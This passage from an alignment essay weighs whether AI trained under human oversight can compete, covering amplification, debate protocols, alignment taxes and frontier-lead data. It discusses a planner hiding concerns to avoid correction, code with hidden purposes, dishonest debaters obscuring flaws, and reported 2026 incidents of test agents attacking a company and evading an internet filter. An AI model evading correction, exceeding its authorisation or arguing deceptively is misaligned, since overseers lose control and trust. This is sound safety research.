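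Suppose a running coach scores three training programmes 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, but they would cut runners' marathon times by 4, 3 and 9 minutes respectively. An agent trained on the coach's scores learns to recommend the first programme, while an agent trained on race times learns to recommend the third. More training on the coach's scores would only make the first agent recommend the wrong programme more consistently.

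Proponents' best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It was the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also imagine training an agent on the human reasoning of earlier periods. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by running experiments, and an agent that never tested its ideas against the world would have kept the beliefs it was trained on. Physics World reports that Silver made a similar case at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, saying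 that giving AI the knowledge humans already have doesn't address how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

I think the argument is right about an unaided expert who rates actions in advance. It is less convincing about overseen training in general, partly because AlphaProof had a perfect checker, which most work doesn't have. Silver and Sutton themselves say that earlier reinforcement learning failed to move from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

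The ceiling also depends on what the overseer can recognise, and amplification is supposed to raise it. If copies of the model could review the research on each programme and check the coach's reasoning for flaws, the third programme might score 9 instead of 3. This works only if the overseer can get the relevant knowledge. If nobody can tell in advance that the third programme is better, even with help, the ceiling doesn't rise.

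An overseer could instead wait for the results. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because the person has eaten the cake. But some results take years. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs real-world trials, and suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. If a trial takes four years, a developer who wants faster feedback has to train on a prediction of its result, so direct training then relies on a forecast too.

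Silver and Sutton do want people to guide the system. They sketch a neural network that serves as the reward function, choosing and combining measurements to suit the user's goal. If a user wants to learn Spanish, for example, the agent might be trained to maximise the user's exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and developers use these reports to adjust the reward function. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of learning. If an agent started making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

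Silver and Sutton's method looks a lot like Christiano's unaligned benchmark, in which people score results that they see through instruments. It also depends on the agent letting people correct it. Alignment researchers have long objected that a sufficiently good planner would treat a likely correction as an obstacle. It could avoid the correction by hiding whatever would cause concern, and users would keep reporting that they were satisfied. Silver and Sutton accept that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret, and that their method can't guarantee perfect alignment. So if they are right that overseen training has a performance ceiling, they have explained why developers will be tempted to stop overseeing an agent's reasons, but not how to do so safely.

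### Two more years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a criticism of Christiano's plan in 2018, and Christiano added replies to it. In an objection about time, Yudkowsky argues that developers can often test whether a system's output does what they asked, but that it is much harder to test that the output does nothing else.

Suppose developers ask an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can run the program on thousands of cubes, count its moves, and use the results as a reward. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, which the cube test would never reveal. A careful team has to solve new basic problems before it can start training, while a team that ignores such risks can start with the cube test straight away. Yudkowsky thinks it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind add up to two extra years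 of development, which would leave a careful developer with a six-month lead 18 months behind.

Christiano's answer relies on two parts of his plan. One is meant to give the amplified overseer enough insight into the AI's reasoning to notice the hidden purpose, and the other to find or rule out situations in which the AI would do something terrible. He called both hard problems, and said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He didn't offer his own estimate of the delay.

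Yudkowsky saw exact imitation of a person's work as an attractive way around the problem, because the imitation would have only the properties that the person gave it, and so no hidden phone signals. But imitating a person's work exactly is harder than surpassing it. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. By the time developers could imitate people closely enough, somebody might already have built a dangerous AI without imitating anyone.

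Christiano agreed, and said he wasn't relying on perfect imitation. His imitators could "mess up all over the place", as long as they never searched for ways to achieve something harmful. Amplification would then have to make up for their mistakes. This may be safer, but it makes the finished system's ability depend even more on amplification.

Yudkowsky recalled an earlier idea of Christiano's in which a million AI predictors would check each other, with human work settling their disagreements. He estimated that this would take at least 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, which is 56,000 years of work at 250 days a year. Christiano thought far fewer samples would do, but he had become pessimistic about the method anyway. Yudkowsky suggested that a slowdown of about twentyfold might be tolerable, while Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

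### Great ability from weak parts

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that he can't see where the ability in iterated amplification would come from. The system is built from parts that are safe partly because they are weak, such as models that imitate a person working for a single day, and no part sees the whole problem. If the parts have to understand everything the system does, the system can't do much that is beyond them. If the system as a whole understands something that none of its parts do, the parts' good intentions don't control how it uses that understanding.

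Yudkowsky asks how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about the error's curvature without calculating all of it. Each worker arrives knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day, but then has to stop. Thousands of workers can pass each other notes, but he doesn't see how any of them would learn calculus well enough to use it in a design. They could still produce the invention by following instructions they didn't understand.

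He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. The room as a whole might order an excellent meal, but the man can't make it order the dishes he likes. In the same way, kind and honest workers couldn't tell whether their invention was serving a good purpose.

Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system made of aligned parts would be aligned. He argued that particular optimisation pressures make systems misaligned, so he wants to start with agents free of these pressures and combine them without adding any. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search together, and that this would put the plan "back to square one". On ability, he thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He traced his disagreement with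 Yudkowsky to how far thinking can be divided into pieces, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which they expected different results.

Yudkowsky's example is less persuasive now than it was in 2018, because pretrained language models can already do a good deal of calculus. A group of them doesn't have to rediscover mathematics from arithmetic. But if the models' ability comes from direct training, then amplification hasn't been shown to produce great ability by itself, and developers have to oversee the direct training as well.

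### People who slow the system down

Another argument from competition is about what happens once the system is in use. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI for neglecting the difference between AI that acts as an agent and AI that serves as a tool. He thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts Yudkowsky's reply that a tool AI would not be trivial to build, and that it wasn't obvious developers would choose to build one.

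A tool AI only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that learn by reinforcement and act on their own. If customers choose the most valuable system, agents will outcompete tool AIs.

Requiring a person to approve every action slows an agent down. Suppose an agent can take 2,000 small actions in an hour, such as opening files, running programs and sending requests. If a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than five and a half hours. Hiring more people doesn't help much if each action depends on the result of the one before. As the agent becomes more reliable, more of the approvals will be for actions that were fine anyway, so people will be more tempted to stop checking.

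Overseen training can avoid this problem because people can supervise a system's training without supervising its use. If overseers judge a million actions during training and the released copies then take ten billion, that is one judgement for every 10,000 actions, and no customer has to wait for a judgement. Overseen training can also produce agents rather than mere tools, because overseers can reward a system for acting well on its own. Gwern's claim that agents learn better is therefore not an argument against oversight itself.

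Human judgement can still slow down the training itself. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a scheme could be uncompetitive, even with excellent data and objectives, if it needs people to step in repeatedly during training. Developers already reduce this delay by training reward models to stand in for people, and Christiano's plan would have models take over much of the overseer's work, so the speed in both cases depends on trusting the models.

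However, training and use may not stay separate. Silver and Sutton want agents to keep learning from experience for months or years, as people do. Such an agent would change every day it was in use, and overseers who had approved it in January might know little about it by June. A developer could stop it from learning after release, but would lose much of the advantage that Silver and Sutton expect from experience. If the developer let it keep learning, overseers would have to keep up with every copy for as long as it ran.

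## The case that a limited gap is acceptable

An overseen system could take longer to build or cost more to run and still do its job, if its developer is far enough ahead or if nobody is competing to do that job. Companies or governments might also agree that everyone should accept the delay and expense of oversight. People who take this view can accept overseen training that falls short of the unaligned benchmark, but they need to know how far short a system can fall before it can no longer compete.

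### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

According to some summaries of his work, Christiano estimates that a safe AI must be about 90 per cent as efficient as its unsafe rivals. The number comes from his essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, on the website Arbital. He measures efficiency by comparing a system's cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. If the cheapest system does a job for $90, a system that is 90 per cent efficient does it for $100.

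The essay is less strict than the summaries about how small the gap must be. Christiano saw "a good chance that society can handle a 10% efficiency gap" and thought it pretty unlikely that society could handle a tenfold one. So he expected 90 per cent efficiency to be good enough, but didn't call it a minimum. He gave no odds for gaps in between, such as a safe system that costs 50 per cent more. The 10 per cent figure is also his judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

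Christiano's numerical reason for fearing the tenfold gap is that investments compound. Suppose money invested in safe AI grows by 5 per cent a year. If unsafe AI is 10 per cent more productive, money invested in it grows by 5.5 per cent a year, and after a decade it is worth about 5 per cent more than the same sum invested safely. If unsafe AI is ten times as productive, the money grows by 50 per cent a year and ends up worth about 35 times as much. A group that started with 1 per cent of the world's investments and put them into unsafe AI would then own about a quarter of the total, if everyone else invested safely. Christiano himself estimates that a tenfold gap would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade, depending on which growth rate he multiplies by ten.

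Even a small gap can be a problem if the unsafe system is only slightly unsafe. Christiano measures safety by the share of a system's output that its user keeps, with the rest going to whatever else the system is pursuing. Suppose the most efficient system produces 100 units, while a perfectly safe one produces 90 and gives them all to its user. If the efficient system diverts 30 units to its own ends, its user gets 70, so even a selfish user should prefer the safe one. If it diverts only 5, its user gets 95, and a selfish user does better with the unsafe system. Christiano warns against attachment to conclusions that rely heavily on this model, but it illustrates why he still wants rules or social pressure to make up for the remaining 10 per cent gap in efficiency.

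He concluded that raising a safe system's efficiency from 10 to 90 per cent is more valuable than raising it from 1 to 10 per cent, because society would probably fail to cope at either 1 or 10 per cent. He also saw no need to focus on reaching 100 per cent. His 2017 standard, which requires the overhead to shrink towards zero as systems grow, is therefore stricter than what he thought society probably needed to survive.

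### How long a lead lasts

Hubinger allows for some delay too, since he asks only whether "a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead" could manage the training. He doesn't say how long a reasonable lead is, but data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, give some idea. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model, and GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023.

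OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it.

A company can keep its lead after its best model is beaten, if the model that beats it is also its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher seven weeks later. A company may also have better models that it hasn't released. But a seven-week lead is a very small difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks is worth just under 2 points. The uncertainty range around GPT-5.5's score alone is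 about 10 points wide.

Other competitors are further behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Suppose a training cycle normally takes 26 weeks from the start of training to release, and oversight makes it longer. The table shows how much of each lead would remain.

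| Longer cycle | Delay | 7-week lead (median time at the top) | 17-week lead (open-weight models) | 30-week lead (Chinese models, average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.6 weeks | 4.4 weeks left | 14.4 weeks left | 27.4 weeks left |
| 50 per cent | 13 weeks | 6 weeks behind | 4 weeks left | 17 weeks left |
| 100 per cent | 26 weeks | 19 weeks behind | 9 weeks behind | 4 weeks left |

A developer seven weeks ahead could therefore lengthen its cycle by up to 27 per cent without falling behind. The two extra years that Yudkowsky feared are about fifteen times that lead. A developer that fell six weeks behind would score about 1.6 points lower, roughly the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. It could survive that commercially, though it would no longer lead the field.

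These figures are for one cycle. If every cycle takes 10 per cent longer, and the developer can't start the next model until the last is finished, the delays add up to nearly eight weeks after three cycles, using up the seven-week lead in about a year and a half. A lead can absorb a one-off delay, such as time spent building better tools for overseers, but not a method that slows every cycle, unless the developer makes up the time elsewhere. Reduced ability also uses up the lead, since a method that permanently lowers a system's score by 2 points sets its developer back as much as a seven-week delay.

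Hubinger's phrase "group of teams" matters because if all the leading American companies adopted the slower training, they wouldn't lose ground to each other, and only their shared lead over everyone else would count. If China trails by its long-run average, they could double the length of their training and still be about four weeks ahead. But that average may be out of date. The highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch AI's 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, is Chinese, so the shared lead is probably closer to four months, and doubling the length of training would put the whole group behind.

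Christiano considered one situation in which a developer's lead could make almost any inefficiency acceptable. If AI went from unremarkable to radically superhuman within days or weeks, the first developer might take over the world before anyone caught up. A safe AI that was ten times less efficient would need ten weeks to do this instead of one, which might be fine unless the lead was only seven weeks, because a reckless rival could then start in week seven and finish in week eight. Christiano thought such a sudden jump unlikely, and doubted that a takeover by one early project was feasible or desirable.

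### Work that nobody else is competing to do

Leike thinks the acceptable gap depends on what the system is for. A 10 per cent performance tax may be too much for a company selling a language model, but *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research. Such a system doesn't have to compete for customers, and everyone benefits if researchers share what it finds.

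Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop, and an untaxed system could do the alignment research for it with $10 million of computing. Leike's tax of 1,000 per cent raises that to $110 million, or 11 per cent of the model's cost. This is a lot of money, but a developer could pay it. At a hundredfold tax, the research would cost as much as the model, so the developer could afford it only if the untaxed cost were much lower.

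The tax also has to stay roughly constant from one generation of models to the next. If it tripled each time and the other costs stayed the same, the research bill would go from $110 million to $310 million and then $910 million. Leike also considers the more hopeful possibility that the research produces a method that works for all later systems. People would then pay for the discovery once, and the tax would matter only if it pushed the total above what humanity could raise in time.

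Spending more makes up for an inefficient research system more easily than for a delay. A developer can run ten times as many chips, but if aligning the system takes an extra year, the research starts a year late. Leike accepts that if alignment research can't keep up with AI's abilities, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which he calls "a very difficult coordination problem". His argument also assumes that enough computing can make up for the lost ability. If the overseen system can't produce the ideas the research needs, running more copies won't help.

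The view that people associate with MIRI goes further and accepts a system that does only one thing. Christiano attributed this partly to MIRI's greater pessimism about alignment. Elsewhere in the same AI Impacts interview, he said that MIRI also defines success differently, as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. His own goal is only to leave the next generation of intelligences, which he expects to be mostly AIs, in roughly as good a position as people are in now. A system might not need to be useful across the economy to meet MIRI's goal if its one ability were enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

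Hubinger lists ways a safe system could reduce the risk of catastrophe. It could show others how to build safe AI, help with alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody could stop them. The last requires a system that is narrow but extraordinarily strong, and its owners would have to use that strength well. Outsiders would have good reason to fear such a system even if it did exactly what it was told.

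A narrow system could also serve a much more modest purpose, which is to help researchers design a safer successor. An AI that was far better than people at proving theorems might do this even if it couldn't handle physical objects. Christiano has accepted that aligned AIs could be useful in this way even if they didn't make full use of the available data and computing. But this would only be a temporary solution, because other developers would keep working on general systems, and the successor would have to arrive before those became dangerous.

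### Making everyone pay

If every developer has to accept the same loss in performance, none loses its lead by doing so. In his Arbital essay, Christiano expected informal pressure to be enough to offset a small gap. Engineers generally prefer to work on projects they believe are good for people, so a reckless project would have a little more trouble hiring them, and a little more of the field's talent would work on safe methods.

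Christiano didn't think a modest gap would require an international agreement. The places where companies can build AI most efficiently could act on their own, and their rules would only have to make unsafe projects slightly harder. If a safe system does a job for $100 and an unsafe one does it for $90, a $10 penalty removes the financial reason to choose the unsafe one. If the safe system costs $900, the penalty has to be $810, and anyone who evades it cuts their costs by 90 per cent. Christiano said he would be surprised if international politics could hold back unsafe systems many times more efficient than the safe ones, and compared the problem to nuclear disarmament.

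If Christiano is right, the performance gap that society can tolerate should grow with the evidence of danger. He told AI Impacts that people don't want to build an AI that destroys what they value, and that the clearer the case against muddling through, the more they can do about it. He thinks MIRI considers the difficulty already plain, and so takes the failure to persuade people as a bad sign. He wasn't yet convinced himself, so he wasn't surprised that others weren't.

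### What developers gave up in 2026

Evidence of danger emerged in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two weeks is more than a quarter of the median time at the top. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

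OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access. It announced a pause in all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

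So leading companies will give up weeks of training, and even a release, once something has gone visibly wrong. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible. But it is poor evidence about overseen training, because a pause is temporary and sets a developer back by the same amount whatever signal it was training on. Neither company committed to a training method that would make all its later models slower to build or less capable.

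Anthropic had already become more reluctant to promise such sacrifices in advance. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Hubinger's idea of using a lead for safety, but it also shows that idea's weakness, because if seven weeks isn't a significant lead, the leading company will usually not have one to use.

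Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hosting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead, but slowing down could eliminate it. Amodei left slowing down to the steps that require other companies and governments to agree.

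## Whether hard tasks can be split into parts people can judge

Training under human oversight might put an AI at a lasting disadvantage, because people can't reliably reward work that they can't judge. Amplification and debate are meant to get around this by splitting hard work into parts that people can judge. If some valuable work can't be split that way, an AI trained without oversight could learn to do it and an overseen one might not.

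### Could a large enough tree of people solve anything?

Supporters of HCH, the unbounded tree of people who pass each other subquestions, hope that it is universal, meaning that a large enough tree could solve any problem that matters even though each person does only a little work. In one sense it is, because a tree of clerks who follow simple rules and write symbols on paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. But the clerks might be running a program that none of them understands, as in Searle's Chinese Room. The tree is useful for oversight only if the people in it understand the steps they take to solve the problem.

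*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, a term from the research organisation Ought, as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give the underlying hypothesis that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps an enormously long one, in which people can understand every step. They consider this roughly equivalent to saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. The model itself may have reached the answer by a shortcut that no person would follow.

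One objection is that some discoveries depend on sudden insight. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for months may see the solution without knowing where it came from, and there is no obvious way to divide that step among helpers. A tree of helpers could instead try a huge number of ideas. If one idea in a million works and a helper can recognise it, a million helpers will probably find it, but this takes a million times as much work as testing one idea.

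Recognising a good idea can also depend on experience that is hard to put into words. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. A physicist may know only that she has solved many similar problems and that one approach looks cleaner. A model trained directly on results can use this kind of knowledge without having to produce an argument that people can check.

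Other tasks seem to need one mind to consider everything at once. Suppose an editor wants to find the contradictions in a 40-chapter novel and gives each chapter to a different reader. None of them will notice that a character who dies in chapter 3 is alive in chapter 31. The editor could have readers compare chapters in pairs, but there are 780 pairs, and finding contradictions that involve three chapters could mean checking 9,880 groups. Comparing summaries would take less work, but readers could miss the contradiction if whoever summarises chapter 3 doesn't realise that the death will matter. Splitting may still be possible, but it takes much more work when the parts affect each other a lot.

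Safety measures may make this worse. A long, persuasive message could manipulate the person reading it, who would then pass a bad answer up the tree. Designers might limit how much each person sees, because very short messages leave less room for manipulation. But someone who sees 30 words at a time can't read a contract and has to rely on other people's descriptions of it, so each limit of this kind makes the tree somewhat less capable.

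### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having people judge a single path through the tree of arguments. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both models do best by being honest, because the opponent would expose a lie.

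In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a debate about prime numbers. Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob says there are eight. Alice has to support her answer, so she says there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob accepts the four and objects to the five. Alice then says there are three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob objects to the two. The judge checks only the five numbers from 6 to 10 instead of all 20, finds one prime, 7, and declares Bob the winner.

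Debate saves the judge much more work when the range is large. Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about the number of primes up to $2^n$. If $n$ is 40, the range contains about a trillion numbers, but halving it 40 times leaves one number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction along the way and test whether the last number is prime.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that a judge could settle a question in ordinary language after hearing only one line of argument. In its example, two AI debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, but Alice should have raised them if either was a better argument for Alaska.

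Debate has some advantages for a developer who wants to stay competitive. It doesn't restrict the design of the network, and Irving and colleagues hope that the best debaters will be about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures. After training, users could take the model's first answer without running a debate.

### What a judge can decide

To see what debate could achieve at best, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The table shows which problems such a judge can settle with different kinds of help.

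| What the judge has | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No help | P | Is this number prime? |
| One answer with evidence for it | NP | Does this number have a prime factor below a limit given in the question, however large the limit is? |
| A debate with polynomially many statements | PSPACE | Who wins this game of Go, if both play perfectly and the number of turns is limited? |
| The same debate, with cross-examination | NEXP | Is there a proof of this claim, even an exponentially long one? |

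PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Alice can win the debate about question $q$ if she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

Irving and colleagues show that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play in a debate leads to the right answer. If the number of statements is fixed instead of growing with the length of the question, debate can solve only problems up to a lower level of the hierarchy between NP and PSPACE.

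Debate alone can't settle problems beyond PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, partly because the judge can read only a limited amount. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about a computation that uses far more memory than the transcript could describe. When Bob asks what the memory held halfway through, she can answer vaguely and decide later what she meant. Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved when she made her claim, so the copy doesn't know which half of the computation he will challenge.

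In the debate about primes, Bob could ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, Alice is right that the range contains two primes, but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the range contains only one. She loses either way, as long as she has to choose before knowing which part of her argument Bob will challenge. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP.

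These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To catch Alice in the debate about primes, Bob has to know the right count for whatever range she names. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known method for counting the primes up to $2^n$ takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is about a million when $n$ is 40 and about $10^{45}$ when $n$ is 300. No computer could come close to carrying out that many steps, so an honest debater couldn't find the right count, even though the judge's job would still be easy.

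Irving and colleagues describe the results as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Even if honest debaters have a winning strategy that they have enough compute to carry out, training might not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on this kind of oversight, because knowing which answers a judge can certify isn't enough to determine which models people can supervise.

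People are also less reliable judges than a program would be. They tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe, and a debater could exploit this. Irving and colleagues argue that once judges are good enough, the models' capacity becomes the main limit on debate, but don't know whether people are that good.

### Debates between people

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI with people standing in for the models. The debaters understood a physics puzzle that the judge found confusing, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge must decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

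Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or drew attention away from weak parts of their arguments. The researchers therefore limited each argument to 250 characters and had the debaters divide their arguments into two to four claims, then choose one disputed claim for the next round.

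These short arguments were often ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air, and the debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. If helpers in a tree can exchange only short messages, they may also have trouble explaining exactly what they mean.

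Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity. The researchers couldn't save a copy of a human debater to question later, so they used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They revised their rules quickly instead of making statistical comparisons, so the experiments show more about how debates fail than about how often they do.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even with better rules, a dishonest debater could make a long argument that contained a fatal error without anyone knowing where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

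Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its prime factors, although a quick test shows that it is not prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong, but to show which half contains a factor he would have to make progress towards finding one. To simplify, suppose they debate only where the smallest factor is. Each time Alice splits the range, Bob has to guess which half contains it. After 20 splits, his chance of having guessed right every time is about one in a million.

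Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's proof that the quick test works. She says it contains a mistake, although she can't say where. Both debates look much the same to the judge. In each, one debater presents a long argument, every step the judge checks seems right, and the other debater insists there is an error somewhere else.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a list of ranges looks very different from a proof that a test works. However, they found that for every physics question they studied, dishonest debaters could make arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones.

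Alice can do this by following a procedure. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is about equally likely to be true or false, and argues for both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. She then defends each of them in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would find the false one less than 10 per cent of the time.

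Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can rely on debate only for problems in a class called MA. In these problems, one side can write out a whole proof, and a checker using random choices can verify it in polynomial time. MA is at most slightly broader than NP, so debate loses most of its advantage.

Amplification has a version of the same problem. A person might split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer correctly. Unless an overseer goes through the whole tree of subquestions, they can't always tell whether the final answer is the one a good split would have produced.

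Barnes has suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in certain circumstances, which researchers could learn to recognise. To make one, a dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors, but researchers may be able to show that it is hard in other subjects, and judges could then place more trust in long arguments about them.

### Writing out the whole argument

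*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring an argument complete enough for people to judge any step. Alice has to show how she knows that part of the range contains no factors, instead of just saying so. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation.

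The motivating example is a model that drafts laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would need to read only a small, fixed number of sentences for each contract, however long it was, and the models would do the rest.

In the simplest version, people always answer the same question in the same way. If the reasoning takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, the honest debater needs on the order of $T\log T$ steps and the program that checks the debate needs $S\log T$. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow. Ignoring constant factors, the debater does about 20 times the original work for a million steps of reasoning, and about 30 times for a billion. This is a modest increase, but Christiano's strictest standard requires the percentage overhead to fall as systems grow.

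The larger problem is that $T$ is the length of the reasoning when a model writes it out for people. If a directly trained model has learned a shortcut and answers a question in 1,000 steps, while an argument people can follow takes a billion, the honest debater does at least a million times as much work. A directly trained model could also give good answers in areas where nobody knows how to write the argument.

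Irving and colleagues thought people using the trained system could stop after the model's first answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate and trust the answer only if the second model found no flaw. People wouldn't have to judge these debates, but running them would add to what customers pay.

### Putting odds on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. She splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

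This means Bob can win without finding the flaw, as long as Alice can't find it either. If Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below some point and none above it, Bob can give each claim a probability of 50 per cent. To beat him, Alice has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factors are either, so Bob wins.

Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can produce such estimates, and so argue honestly, without using much more computation than Alice uses to argue dishonestly. Their proof builds his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. It covers his average result over many questions, not every single debate.

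Alice can find it harder to win when she is honest. Suppose she makes a correct argument whose conclusion depends on all 1,000 of its steps. Bob gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, so he expects one mistake on average. Each of his estimates is slightly too low, but by too little for Alice to gain much from challenging it, so she can lose even though every step is correct.

To be sure of winning, Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. One is enough, even if many unstable arguments also exist. If she doesn't have one, the judge rejects her answer even though it is correct. These rejections make the system less useful but no less safe, because Bob can still beat false arguments, stable or not. The developer therefore loses some performance in exchange for oversight.

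A July 2026 revision of the work corrected an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the probability of each part separately.

### How much an argument can depend on one part

The later protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems, but Bob no longer has to estimate probabilities. He either objects that the conclusion depends too much on a few parts or chooses a part for closer inspection.

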